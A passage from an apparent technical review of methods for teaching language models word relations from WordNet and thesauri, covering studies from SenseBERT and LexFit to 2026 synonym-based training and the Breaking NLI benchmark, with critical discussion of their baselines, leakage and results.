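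For GLUE, the group trained its own BERT on the same text, so the comparison is fair. The overall score rose from 77.5 to 77.9. The score on MNLI, the task with contradictions, stayed at 83.6. As with LIBERT, the largest gain was in judging grammar, from 50.1 to 54.6, while the score for rating sentence similarity fell by about two points.

SenseBERT could hardly have improved at telling opposites apart, because its labels don't separate them. Nearly all descriptive adjectives share one supersense, including *cheap* and *expensive*. The program also skips words of up to three letters, since such words often count as abbreviations, so *hot*, *big* and *old* get no label.

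### Hypernym classes

The labels in Bai, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, are narrower. Their models predict the next word, as GPT does, and they wanted to help with rare words. A model that seldom meets *magnesium* may still learn where a metal fits. The method has five steps:

1. The program looks up each noun in WordNet and takes its most common sense, provided that sense has a long enough chain of hypernyms above it.
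2. It finds the hypernym at the sixth level from the top. For *iron* and *magnesium* this is "metallic element", and for *desk* it is "instrumentality". (At the second level all three would be "physical entity".)
3. It replaces the noun with that class in the training text. A sentence about a torch, a stadium and a magnesium candle becomes one about an instrumentality, a structure and a metallic element instrumentality.
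4. The model trains on the altered text with the usual loss, −log *p*(next item), where the next item can be a word or a class.
5. For the first 12% of training, 80% of the steps use altered text. After that, all of them use the original text.

In the altered steps, the classes appear in both the input and the prediction targets, so this method changes the sentences to some extent. By the end of training, the model is an ordinary next-word predictor.

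Bai and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 36.5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 36.5 words. On a Wikipedia dataset of 103 million words, perplexity fell from 36.5 to 35.9 for the smallest model and from 17.1 to 17.0 for the best. On abstracts of scientific papers, the improvements were 0.4 and 0.75. The gains were consistent but small, and were largest for the rarest words, as the group had hoped.

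Small changes to the method removed its benefit. The original version reached a validation perplexity of 34.1, against 34.5 for a model with no classes. The program replaces only words that occur fewer than 6,000 times. Replacing common words too, which added about 1,100 words to a list of some 72,000, raised the perplexity to 40.1. Predicting the class as a separate task alongside the word, roughly as SenseBERT does, gave between 36.0 and 46.1. Predicting the class first and then a word within that class gave 36.3. Bai and colleagues attribute this last result to wrong labels, since the program assigns a sense without looking at the sentence. Their successful method can recover from wrong labels because it finishes by training on the original text.

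They didn't test inference or any other task, so the effect on contradictions is unknown. The classes contain no information about opposites. *Love* and *hate* are both emotions, so if both were rare enough, they would get the same class early in training, and later training on ordinary text would have to separate them.

### Synset prediction

The German error analysis ended with a proposal to pretrain on parts of speech and on WordNet or GermaNet. Some of the same researchers then tried the idea, though in English and with WordNet. Pielka, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Linguistically Informed Multi-Objective Transformer Pre-Training for Natural Language Inference*, started from a finished BERT model and trained it on extra tasks before fine-tuning it for inference on SNLI. They tested three tasks, alone and in combination:

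- **Part-of-speech tagging:** the model labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on.
- **Parent prediction:** the model identifies the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "The lady is weeding her garden", *garden* depends on *weeding*.
- **Synset prediction:** the model labels each noun, verb and adjective with a WordNet synset.

Existing software supplied the labels for all three, so nobody had to annotate anything. The labels for synset prediction come about as follows:

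1. The tokenizer splits "The lady is weeding her garden" into tokens. *Weeding* becomes *we*, *ed* and *ing*.
2. The program looks up each noun, verb and adjective in WordNet. *Lady* has three synsets, named lady.n.01, dame.n.02 and lady.n.03. The first is a polite word for any woman, the second a refined woman and the third a British noblewoman.
3. It takes the first synset on the list, because WordNet puts the most common sense first. *Lady* therefore gets lady.n.01, meaning the first noun sense of *lady*.
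4. It gives every token of a word the same label, and gives words like *the* and *her* a label that means "no synset".

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| The | no synset |
| lady | lady.n.01 |
| is | be.v.01 |
| we, ed, ing | weed.v.01 (three times) |
| her | no synset |
| garden | garden.n.01 |

A small classifier then turns the hidden state of each token into a probability for every label. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question:

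−log *p*(correct label) − Σ log(1 − *p*(wrong label)).

If the only labels were *lady*, *weed* and *garden*, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 at the token *lady*, the loss would be 0.36 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.69. Training reduces this loss by raising the probability of *lady* and lowering the other two.

This task is much easier than SenseBERT's. The method's description doesn't mention hiding words, so the model sees *lady* when it has to label *lady*. The first-sense rule also gives the noun *lady* the same label in every sentence, so a model can do well by memorising one label per word. In the example sentence, the labels contain little more than each word's base form and part of speech, because each of the four synsets contains only one word.

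Two synonyms get the same label only if their shared meaning is listed first for both, as it is for *cheap* and *inexpensive*. *Lady* and *dame* are both in dame.n.02, but the rule labels them lady.n.01 and dame.n.01. Pielka and colleagues argue that the rule should cause little noise because most words have only one meaning. Most words in the dictionary may have only one, but common words tend to have several.

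Antonyms get different labels, but so do unrelated words, and the loss treats confusing *cheap* with *expensive* the same as confusing it with *purple*. The model does have to distinguish *cheap* from *expensive* to label them correctly, but it already has to do that to predict hidden words correctly in ordinary pretraining.

### What the SNLI scores show

The table gives results on the SNLI test set for BERT's 12-layer model. F1 is shown separately for each label.

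| Extra tasks | Accuracy | F1, contradiction | F1, entailment | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Parts of speech | 90.0 | 92.4 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Parents | 89.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| Synsets | 89.9 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| Parts of speech and parents | 90.2 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 86.5 |
| Parts of speech and synsets | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Parents and synsets | 89.9 | 92.6 | 90.6 | 86.3 |
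| All three | 89.9 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 86.4 |

(A second table in the paper gives the entailment score for parts of speech and synsets as 91.1, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

Synset prediction raised accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 for part-of-speech tagging, which gives the model no information about synonyms or antonyms. The difference is about ten of the roughly 9,800 labelled test pairs.

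If predicting synsets had helped BERT recognise opposites, its score on the contradiction label should have risen the most. It rose the least, by 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for entailment and 2.1 for neutral. Part-of-speech tagging gave almost the same pattern of gains (0.8, 1.2 and 2.2), so synset prediction had no advantage over it.

Extra training is the simplest explanation for the gain. The researchers trained the model on the extra tasks for "a few epochs" (passes over the data) using the SNLI training sentences, while the baseline went straight to fine-tuning. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, so the extra passes exposed it to more photo captions, whatever the labels were. A fairer baseline would have trained for the same number of epochs on the same sentences, predicting hidden words or even random labels. Without one, the results don't support the researchers' conclusion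 that the extra knowledge caused the gain.

Combining parts of speech with synsets gave the best accuracy, 90.4%. Adding parent prediction to that pair lowered accuracy to 89.9%, although parent prediction helped on its own. Differences this small, including the 0.4 points that the synsets seem to add, may well be due to chance, and Pielka and colleagues don't report repeating any run with a different random seed.

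XLM-RoBERTa, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT, scored 91.5% both with and without the extra tasks, and its F1 for contradictions stayed at 94.5. Pielka and colleagues found this encouraging for small models, because the extra tasks had closed more than half of BERT's gap to the larger model. XLM-RoBERTa may also have failed to improve because its more extensive pretraining had already taught it what the extra tasks teach.

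They never tested antonyms, and the paper doesn't classify the errors that disappeared. So the study that came most directly from the complaint about antonyms and synonyms doesn't show whether those errors became rarer. It also left out German, which the group listed as future work.

A follow-up in Arabic, *Improving Natural Language Inference in Arabic using Transformer Models* (Saad Al Deen, Pielka and colleagues, 2023), trained models to recognise names of people, places and organisations instead of using synsets. It then fine-tuned them using a dataset of 14,758 sentence pairs, with a fifth kept for testing. It compared AraBERT, which was trained on Arabic news, with a smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa.

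| | Inference, before | Inference, after | Contradiction detection, before | Contradiction detection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 75.3% | 76.8% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 78.7% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 86.8% |

The pattern matches the English study. The model with less pretraining gained 1.5 points on inference and the other hardly changed. This time, the training labels contained no information about synonyms or opposites. The extra training used a separate set of about 4,000 texts, so more practice on the test domain can't fully explain the gain. But 1.5 points is only about 44 test pairs, and the study again reports no repeated runs.

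### Forgiving a synonym

A smaller change keeps the hidden word as the answer but stops penalising some other guesses. In "an adaptive immune system whose ___ function", the hidden word is *primary*. *Main* also fits, but masked language modelling treats it as no better than an unrelated word such as *banana*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call such guesses false negatives and test two remedies in *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*.

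Their "hard correction" uses WordNet to list the synonyms of every word in the model's vocabulary before training. During training, the program compares the model's top guess with the hidden word. If the guess is a listed synonym of the hidden word, the program leaves the position out of the loss. Otherwise, the usual loss, −log *p*(hidden word), applies.

Their "soft regularization" doesn't need a wordnet. It adds 1 − cos(*e*, *e*′) to the usual loss, where *e* is the model's input vector for the hidden word and *e*′ is its input vector for the word it predicts. Training then moves the two vectors closer together.

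The two remedies treat opposites differently. Suppose the hidden word is *hot* and the model guesses *cold*. Hard correction penalises the guess as before, because *cold* isn't a synonym of *hot*. It would skip a synonym without rewarding it, so the training signal does distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Soft regularization moves *cold* toward *hot*, as it would with any wrong guess. Opposites are among the most likely wrong guesses, so this could make the confusion worse.

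This change affects few predictions. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the model's guess was a WordNet synonym of the hidden word in 1.3% to 1.6% of predictions, and about 7% of the text sequences contained at least one such case. The share grew slightly during training, because a model's mistakes become more sensible as it improves.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT and ELECTRA, a similar model that learns by spotting words replaced by a smaller network. They trained each baseline for as many steps as the modified versions, which avoids the main weakness of the synset study. The scores are from GLUE's development data.

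| | GLUE average: baseline | Hard | Soft | MNLI: baseline | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 82.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| ELECTRA, small | 80.4 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| ELECTRA, base | 87.7 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

The gains are modest and largest for the small ELECTRA, the only model trained from scratch rather than from published weights. Soft regularization did about as well as hard correction, and sometimes better, even though it brings antonyms closer together. Either this does little harm, or GLUE isn't sensitive enough to detect the harm.

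One comparison does favour WordNet. When the researchers replaced its synonym lists with each word's ten nearest neighbours among static word vectors, the small ELECTRA's average rose by 0.2 points instead of 1.0. They attribute the smaller gain to noisier lists. Such neighbours often include opposites (*expensive* had *cheaper* near it before counter-fitting), so training would have accepted some guesses that reverse the meaning. But the lists also contain other wrong words, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

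They also tested synonyms directly, which is rare in this literature. They replaced words in questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer in a passage, with WordNet synonyms. For the small ELECTRA, this lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 6.0 points in the baseline, 2.7 with hard correction, and 3.0 with soft regularization.

This is evidence of better synonym handling, but with reservations. All the percentages are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests the test had only 300 questions. If so, the baseline lost 18 answers and hard correction lost 8. The synonyms in the test also came from the same database as the ones in training. There was no matching test that swapped words for their antonyms.

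### Rewarding every wording

In 2026 several studies went further and rewarded next-word models for predicting a synonym. They all further trained models that were already pretrained, so they changed the models' answers but not the original pretraining.

In *Beyond Tokens* (2026), Iyer, Somani and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to predict synonyms or hypernyms of the nouns in about 8,000 sentences. The synonyms came either from WordNet or from a language model that had read the sentence. One version of the loss averages −log *p* over all the accepted words, so every synonym has to become likely. The paper uses "synonym" loosely, giving *pie* and *cookie* for *cake*. These are co-hyponyms, and "She baked a pie" doesn't follow from "She baked a cake".

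On SNLI, one of seven tests after fine-tuning, the eight models trained on WordNet synonyms scored between 33.3% and 85.4%, while a baseline trained only on next-word prediction scored 87.2%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the fine-tuning evidently failed in some runs. With that much variation, the SNLI results can't show a benefit, although the paper concludes that its method consistently beat the baselines.

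Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, took the synonyms from the model's predictions instead of WordNet. For "this sticker can be placed here", the accepted words include *placed*, *attached* and *put*. The loss is −log of their total probability, the same form as the first term in SenseBERT's loss. If the three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Ordinary training would count only *placed*, for a loss of 1.61.

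The controls are much better than in the older work. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds and compared the model trained with synonyms to models that had random words in place of the synonyms, extra text with synonyms swapped in, or more weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The real synonyms gave the best agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity and improved scores on science questions, but made no difference on common-sense questions.

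One of the researchers' two ways of choosing synonyms could let antonyms in. It takes the model's 100 most likely words and keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and a hidden state with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the original's. After "The shop is", *open* and *closed* might both pass. In the other method, a language model chooses the words that preserve the meaning, which should exclude most antonyms. The researchers spot-checked the lists but don't report how many antonyms they contained.

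In October 2026, Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, brought WordNet back as one of three sources. They place their method in a line that includes SenseBERT and LIBERT. It uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a group of interchangeable words:

1. WordNet and two language models propose synonyms for 2.3 million occurrences of nouns, verbs and adjectives. WordNet had any to offer for only a fifth of the words.
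2. A third language model keeps the ones that fit the sentence. In one text, the word after "practice the following sun" is *safety*. The model kept *protection*, *prevention* and *care* and rejected *security*, among others.
3. A program merges overlapping groups into concepts. One of them contains *safety*, *protection* and *security*.
4. During training, the program converts the model's probabilities for words into probabilities for concepts, dividing each word's probability evenly among the concepts it belongs to. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model gave *safety* and *protection* 32.1% each. *Safety* belongs to nine concepts and *protection* to 22, so they contribute 3.6 and 1.5 points to the shared concept, which has 5.2% in total.
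5. The target for that concept is 68.7%. The loss is −Σ *q* log *p*, where *q* is the target for each concept and *p* the model's probability for it. Reducing it raises *safety* most and *protection* a little.

Across nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with three seeds, training with concepts improved accuracy on science questions by 0.5 to 1.9 points over the same training without them. It also beat a control with shuffled synonyms in most cases, but again gave no clear gain on common sense.

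The synonyms may not be what raised these scores. Zheng and Shani also gave the same extra weight to the word that actually occurs in the text, without using synonyms, and reached comparable results on the downstream tasks. The synonyms did make the model give more probability to other words that fit the meaning.

None of these three studies trains or tests models on antonyms. Their methods treat an antonym of *cheap* like any other word outside the accepted group, such as *purple*. Among the 2026 methods, Wang and colleagues' sense distillation pushes a model away from antonyms, but only about 14% of the tokens in its training text have listed synonyms and antonyms.

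## Teaching word relations to an already pretrained model

Pretraining a model from scratch with an extra task about word relations costs more than most research groups can afford. Training an already pretrained model a little further on word pairs or definitions can take as little as a few minutes on one graphics card. However, the further training can make the model forget what it learned before, which is why Mircea and Cheung failed when they added BALAUR's heads to an existing model. The results are also easy to overrate, because a model may learn to label *hot* and *cold* as opposites when it sees the two words alone, yet not use this when it compares "The soup is hot" with "The soup is cold".

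### Sorting synonyms from antonyms

The simplest method uses a thesaurus as a list of labelled examples. In *Training on Lexical Resources*, Church, Cai and Bian (2022) converted Fallows's 1898 thesaurus into 58,494 training pairs, labelled 0 for synonyms and 1 for antonyms. BERT receives the two words as a sentence pair, and a small classifier gives each label a score. After fine-tuning, *good* and *bad* scored −3.95 for "synonym" and 4.54 for "antonym", which a softmax converts to a probability of over 99.9% that they are antonyms. *Bad* and *evil* scored 4.44 for "synonym" and −5.00 for "antonym".

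The group repeated this with three existing sets of adjective, noun and verb pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs was 88% to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then looked at how the test pairs related to the training pairs.

Synonym and antonym pairs form a network, so the usual random split puts parts of the same network in both the training and validation data. Of the 398 adjective pairs kept for validation, 99 were also in the training data with the words in the opposite order, and another 80 were two links apart there. For example, *innocent* and *harmless* are both linked to *harmful*. A program can label such a pair without knowing what any word means, by finding the path between the two words and counting the antonym links. Each antonym link reverses the meaning, so an odd number suggests antonyms and an even number suggests synonyms.

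| Test pairs | Fine-tuned BERT, all pairs | Counting rule, pairs with a path | Share of pairs with a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 90.8% | 90.6% | 75% |
| Nouns | 87.7% | 98.3% | 30% |
| Verbs | 90.6% | 88.2% | 65% |
| Fallows thesaurus | 94.7% | 94.9% | 91% |

The counting rule does about as well as BERT wherever it applies, so the scores can't show that BERT understands opposition, though this doesn't prove that BERT exploits the paths. Church and colleagues warn that published work using these datasets may need to be retracted. Accuracy also fell sharply when the training and test sets came from different parts of speech: BERT trained on noun pairs got only 65.7% of the adjective pairs right.

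They then tried a task that let them control which words the model had seen. The model must predict how far apart two words are in ratings of pleasantness, intensity and dominance, which cover 20,000 words (*open* is 0.06 from *unfold* and 0.50 from *close*). On new pairs of words it had seen in training, BERT's predictions had an *R*² of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On pairs of words absent from training, *R*² was only 0.092. ERNIE, Baidu's model of the same type, scored 0.990 and 0.075. After training on a million pairs, the models had evidently learned a position for each word but little that carried over to other words.

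Some of what the models learned did carry over through word parts. The thesaurus-trained BERT separated *ungrockable* and *grockless* from *grockable* and *grocking*, although *grock* isn't an ordinary English word. LIBERT's gains on negating prefixes also suggest this kind of carryover. Thesaurus training had an ugly side effect too, as BERT classed *black* and *evil* as synonyms, and also *white* and *good*. The only evidence for sentences is a clustering of six examples, such as "she loves me not" and "she hates me". Based on this clustering, Church and colleagues suggest that some of what the model learned about words may carry over to negation.

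A Turkish project, *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026), applied the same design on a larger scale. It used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 827,000 pairs as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, for about $65, and took 16,000 more pairs from a dictionary. Its best classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the three labels' F1 scores) of 90%. Gemini's labels cover 110,000 terms, so each term appears in about 15 pairs, and a random split would leave few test words unseen in training. The classifier is also separate from any language model. It filters candidates for a synonym database, which only requires sorting isolated pairs.

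### Reversing the meaning of a question

Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, asked whether a model changes its answer when the meaning of the input is reversed. They ran three tests on pretrained models:

- In 3,360 negated statements such as "A bird cannot ___", the answer to the original statement, *fly*, is now wrong. The larger BERT still put a wrong answer first in 13.3% of cases and the larger RoBERTa in 15.7%. The smaller versions did so less often (9.6% and 11.5%).
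- About 27,000 prompts ask for a synonym or an antonym, as in "happy is the synonym of ___". An answer with the opposite relation counts as an error. The larger BERT made this error with its first guess in 36.7% of cases and the larger RoBERTa in 27.9%.
- A classifier must tell synonym pairs from antonym pairs, with 33,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. The pairs come from ConceptNet, a free database of everyday facts and word relations.

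In the second test, averaged over the models, 41.9% of first guesses were wrong when the prompt asked for an antonym and only 1.4% when it asked for a synonym. The main cause was copying. Completing "demand is an antonym of ___" with *demand* counts as an error, but repeating the word in a synonym prompt does not. The test therefore doesn't directly show that models confuse opposites, since they seldom offered an antonym as a synonym and mostly failed to respond to the word *antonym*.

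For the third test, Jang and colleagues first froze the model and trained only the classifier. BERT's accuracy was close to chance. When they trained the whole model, accuracy rose above 80% for every model and above 90% for several. They took the gap as a sign that the hidden states contain little information about word meaning and that full fine-tuning learns the answers from the training pairs. They don't mention keeping the test words out of training, so the paths that Church and colleagues found may have helped here too.

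### Matching words with definitions

Their remedy is a task called meaning-matching, which they insert between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model reads a word and a sentence and decides whether the sentence defines the word:

1. A program collects about 150,000 English definitions from WordNet and a second dictionary dataset.
2. For each word it adds ten false definitions that belong to other words. (Ten worked better than three, five or twenty.)
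3. It repeats the true pair ten times, so that true and false pairs balance.
4. The model trains on these pairs for up to 15 passes.

*Cheap* and *expensive* appear in the same sentences, but their definitions differ on price, so definitions can supply information that context leaves out. However, the task has no antonym label. If the program picks the false definitions at random, *cheap* will rarely be paired with the definition of *expensive*, and the model will mostly practise rejecting unrelated definitions.

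The table gives accuracy on the synonym-antonym test, averaged over five runs.

| | Frozen model, before | Frozen model, after | Whole model trained, before | Whole model trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24 layers | 53.5% | 59.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| RoBERTa, large | 69.1% | 86.2% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| ELECTRA, large | 72.7% | 82.9% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| ELECTRA, small | 63.9% | 61.2% | 80.9% | 82.0% |

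After the additional training, the hidden states of the large models clearly carried more information about synonyms and antonyms, but almost all of this gain disappeared when training the classifier could also adjust the whole model. On the prompts, the larger BERT's error rate fell from 36.7% to 18.9%, but its copying fell even more, from 40.3% of answers to 19.6%, so less copying could explain the entire improvement.

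The gains did not carry over to inference. On matched MNLI, the larger BERT went from 85.5% to 85.7%, RoBERTa from 90.2% to 90.3% and ELECTRA from 90.9% to 90.8%, all within the variation between runs. Although RoBERTa's hidden states had gained 17 points on word pairs, its ability to spot contradictions between sentences hardly changed. The larger gains on GLUE were on tasks with little training data, such as judging grammar, where BERT and RoBERTa improved by about two points.

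Jang and colleagues also tested inference pairs with added negation. The smaller BERT scored 48.0% on the SNLI version and 61.8% on the MNLI version, compared with 46.0% and 60.9% for BERTNOT, an earlier method that trains a model to avoid words that negation makes false. Jang and colleagues give no score for plain BERT on these sets, so it is unclear how much the definitions helped. The definitions contain many negations, which may explain the result better than anything the model learned about opposite words.

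The large models kept their general ability, as their stable GLUE scores show. The small version of ELECTRA, with 13 million parameters, lost accuracy on the frozen test, and its parameters changed far more than those of the large models. Jang and colleagues suspect that it forgot some of what it had learned, which would mean that a model needs spare capacity to learn the new task.

### LexFit

In *LEXFIT*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2021) tried to make BERT produce good vectors for words in isolation. For English, they trained it on LIBERT's million synonym pairs and 380,873 antonym pairs, all from WordNet and Roget's Thesaurus. WordNet has only a few thousand antonym pairs, so most of the antonyms must come from Roget's looser groupings. For German and six other languages, they translated the English pairs automatically.

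BERT processes each word of a pair separately, and the average of its token vectors becomes the word's vector. In the ranking version of the loss, a synonym has to score higher than the other words in the batch:

−*S*(*w*, *v*) + log Σ exp(*S*(*w*, *u*)),

where *w* and *v* are synonyms, *u* runs over the second words of the other pairs, and *S* is 20 times the cosine similarity. Suppose *cheap* has a similarity of 0.5 to *inexpensive*, 0.6 to *costly* and 0.1 to *banana*. The loss is −10 + 12 = 2. If training raises the similarity to *inexpensive* to 0.7, the loss falls to −2. *Costly* gets pushed away here, but only because it happened to be in the same batch.

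A second version trains a classifier on the two vectors and the differences between them. The labels are "synonym" and "no relation", with "antonym" added in some runs. The same method can therefore be compared with and without antonyms, which the studies of BALAUR and LIBERT did not do. The scores below are multiplied by 100. Similarity is the correlation with human ratings. Relation prediction is the F1 for sorting pairs into synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, part-whole pairs and unrelated pairs. Simplification is accuracy in replacing a hard word.

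| | Similarity, English | Similarity, German | Relations, English | Relations, German | Simplification, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before | 46.7 | 31.3 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Synonyms, ranking | 73.6 | 49.7 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 83.8 |
| Synonyms, classifier | 64.3 | 43.7 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 84.8 |
| Synonyms and antonyms, classifier | 67.8 | 45.3 | 75.5 | 70.3 | 84.0 |

Adding antonym pairs raised similarity scores by 3.5 points in English and 1.6 in German, and relation prediction scores by 1.5 and 1.9. It slightly lowered simplification scores. The antonyms evidently helped, although the 380,000 extra pairs also lengthened training, which may explain some of the gain. Ranking synonyms without any antonyms gave better similarity scores than the classifier trained on both, so the choice of loss mattered more for similarity than the antonyms did.

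To prevent leakage, Vulić and colleagues removed every test pair of the similarity and relation tasks from the training data. In a stricter experiment, they excluded all words that occur in the similarity tests and trained on only 5,000 pairs. The English similarity score still reached 65.0, so the model had not just memorised its list. A BERT with random parameters, trained on the full list, scored 23.1. From this they argue that BERT already encodes a good deal about synonyms after pretraining, and that training on the pairs only exposes this knowledge.

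Attract-Repel worked well on static vectors even when they were initialized randomly, because most of the information about word relations came from the lexical resource. In LexFit, the resource seems to add a small correction to a model that had already learned most of these relations from text.

None of LexFit's four tasks uses inference, and the study doesn't measure what happened to BERT's other abilities. Ferret (2024), in *Language Models and Semantic Relations*, repeated the procedure and had the model rate the similarity of sentence pairs, with no training on that task. The correlation with human ratings rose from 48.2 to 72.2. Ferret got 71.7, which is not significantly different, by training instead on 18,430 noun pairs that a program had extracted from Wikipedia with the help of language models. Only about a quarter of those pairs are synonyms in WordNet, so accurate synonym knowledge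 can't explain most of the improvement. Training a model to pull any sensible pairs together and push the rest apart seems to be enough.

Precise synonyms did matter for individual words. The thesaurus pairs raised the SimLex-999 score from 49.7 to 65.0, while the extracted pairs raised it only to 50.9. Ferret also split one evaluation by whether a noun had appeared in the extracted training pairs. The share of nouns whose nearest neighbour was a synonym rose from 23.5% to 35.8% for those that had appeared, and from 15.4% to 18.9% for the others. The training therefore generalised somewhat to nouns outside the pairs, but improved the nouns in them much more.

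### TaxoLLaMA

Larger generative models can learn word relations by answering questions about them. In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 on 44,772 hypernym examples from WordNet. Each prompt gives a word with its definition and asks for all its hypernyms. For *tiger*, defined as a large striped cat, the target answer is "big cat". The definition specifies which sense of the word is meant, which earlier methods mostly left unspecified. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

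To check for leakage, they trained a second version on 36,775 examples, leaving out every WordNet entry that occurs in the tests. On finding English hypernyms, the full version had a mean reciprocal rank (times 100) of 38.1 and the reduced version 37.7, so overlap with the test words explains little of the score. Further training on the task itself raised the scores to 54.4 and 51.6, against 45.2 for the best earlier system. In Italian, the full version scored 2.0 before this further training and 51.6 after it. The model had the best published result on 11 of 16 tests, but the main comparisons are with older systems, not plain Llama 2, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from WordNet.

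The test most relevant to antonyms uses pairs of sentences that differ in one verb, such as an audience applauding or observing a comedian. The pairs include antonyms, synonyms and entailments. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model compute how surprising each verb would be as a hypernym of the other, and used the ratio as its confidence in an entailment. The full version had an average precision of 51.6, below four older systems (58.4 to 67.5), while a version trained only on verbs reached 69.5. The researchers don't report results for the antonym pairs alone, but they found that the model tends to mistake synonyms for hypernyms. This is unsurprising because its training contained only one relation. They didn't test whether the training had harmed its general abilities.

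TaxoLLaMA learned from nouns and verbs but not adjectives, which make up half of the filtered antonym pairs in WordNet. The 2025 study *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* trained it and other models further on 211 adjectives with hand-picked hypernyms. The researchers wanted the models to supply links that the Open English Wordnet lacks, which is the reverse of injecting WordNet knowledge into a model.

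### Sentence-embedding models

Most recent work of this kind concerns sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search program can find similar texts. If a model confuses opposites, a search for open shops may return closed ones. *Sentence Smith* (2025) changed sentences in controlled ways and found that replacing a word with its antonym misled embedding models in 31% of cases, compared with about 9% for replacing a word with a more general one.

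Negation is just as difficult. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found that in almost a quarter of cases, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence people had rated as a near-paraphrase. Fine-tuning on negation might fix this but harm search by topic, for which a sentence and its negation are close. Cao therefore leaves the model unchanged, measures how much each embedding dimension helps to separate paraphrases from negations, and gives the helpful dimensions more weight only in tasks where negation matters.

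The most careful fine-tuning study is by Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*. They trained a sentence-embedding model on 3.3 million pairs from WordNet and Wiktionary, which match words with their synonyms or definitions. The total loss is

*L* = *L*_synonyms + *L*_definitions + 0.7 *L*_paired definitions + 0.5 *L*_false definitions.

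The first three terms are contrastive, as in BALAUR, and pull equivalent texts together. The last pushes a word away from false definitions generated by rule. None of the test concepts appeared in training.

Before training, the probability that the model rated a word's correct definition as closer to the word than a negated one was 0.47. Afterwards it was 0.98. The share of words whose definition appeared among the first ten search results rose from 55.2% to 65.4%. Adding false definitions to the training improved the separation of true from false definitions by between 0.19 and 0.46 but had no effect on search. Evidently, a model needs explicit counterexamples, as well as synonyms and correct definitions, to learn what a word does not mean. However, the test negations seem to come from the same kind of rules as the training negations, so 0.98 may overstate how well the model would handle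 negations that people write.

The training also made the model worse at phrases like *fake gun*, where the adjective cancels part of the noun's meaning, though it helped with phrases like *red car*, where the adjective simply narrows the noun. Mohr and colleagues attribute the decline to training that rewards only equivalence. Phrases like *fake gun* depend on exclusion, as antonymy does, because a fake gun isn't a gun.

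Newer and larger embedding models still need such training. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 of them on statements from formal descriptions of concepts. The best, the smallest of three Qwen3 models, got 73.9% of the comparisons between right and wrong statements correct, but only 57.2% when the wrong statement was a near-copy that contradicted the right one. Contrastive fine-tuning brought large gains on the comparisons, as it had for Mohr and colleagues.

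## Giving the model WordNet relations as it reads a sentence pair

The methods so far train the model to store WordNet's knowledge in its parameters. Another approach leaves pretraining unchanged and uses a program to look up WordNet relations whenever the model reads a sentence pair. For "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed", the program finds that *open* and *closed* are antonyms and gives the model this information along with the sentences, both during fine-tuning and in later use. The model still has to learn what follows from the relation, but it doesn't have to memorise which words are antonyms. Researchers have also tested these lookup methods on antonyms more directly than they have tested the pretraining methods, because a suitable test appeared in 2018.

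### Changing one word of a caption

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, doubted that models with high SNLI scores knew simple facts about words. They built their test, usually called Breaking NLI, in four steps:

1. They collected words in categories such as colours, drinks, countries, antonyms and synonyms from websites for people learning English. They also took antonyms from WordNet, keeping pairs with the same part of speech and similar GloVe vectors.
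2. A program took a premise from SNLI's training data and replaced one word. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar" (a contradiction), and a *sad* girl became an *unhappy* one (an entailment).
3. The program dropped sentences in which the new word and its neighbour form a sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Otherwise, swapping *Jordan* for *Syria* would have produced a basketball player called Michael Syria.
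4. Three crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the two sentences describe the same event. The majority determined the label.

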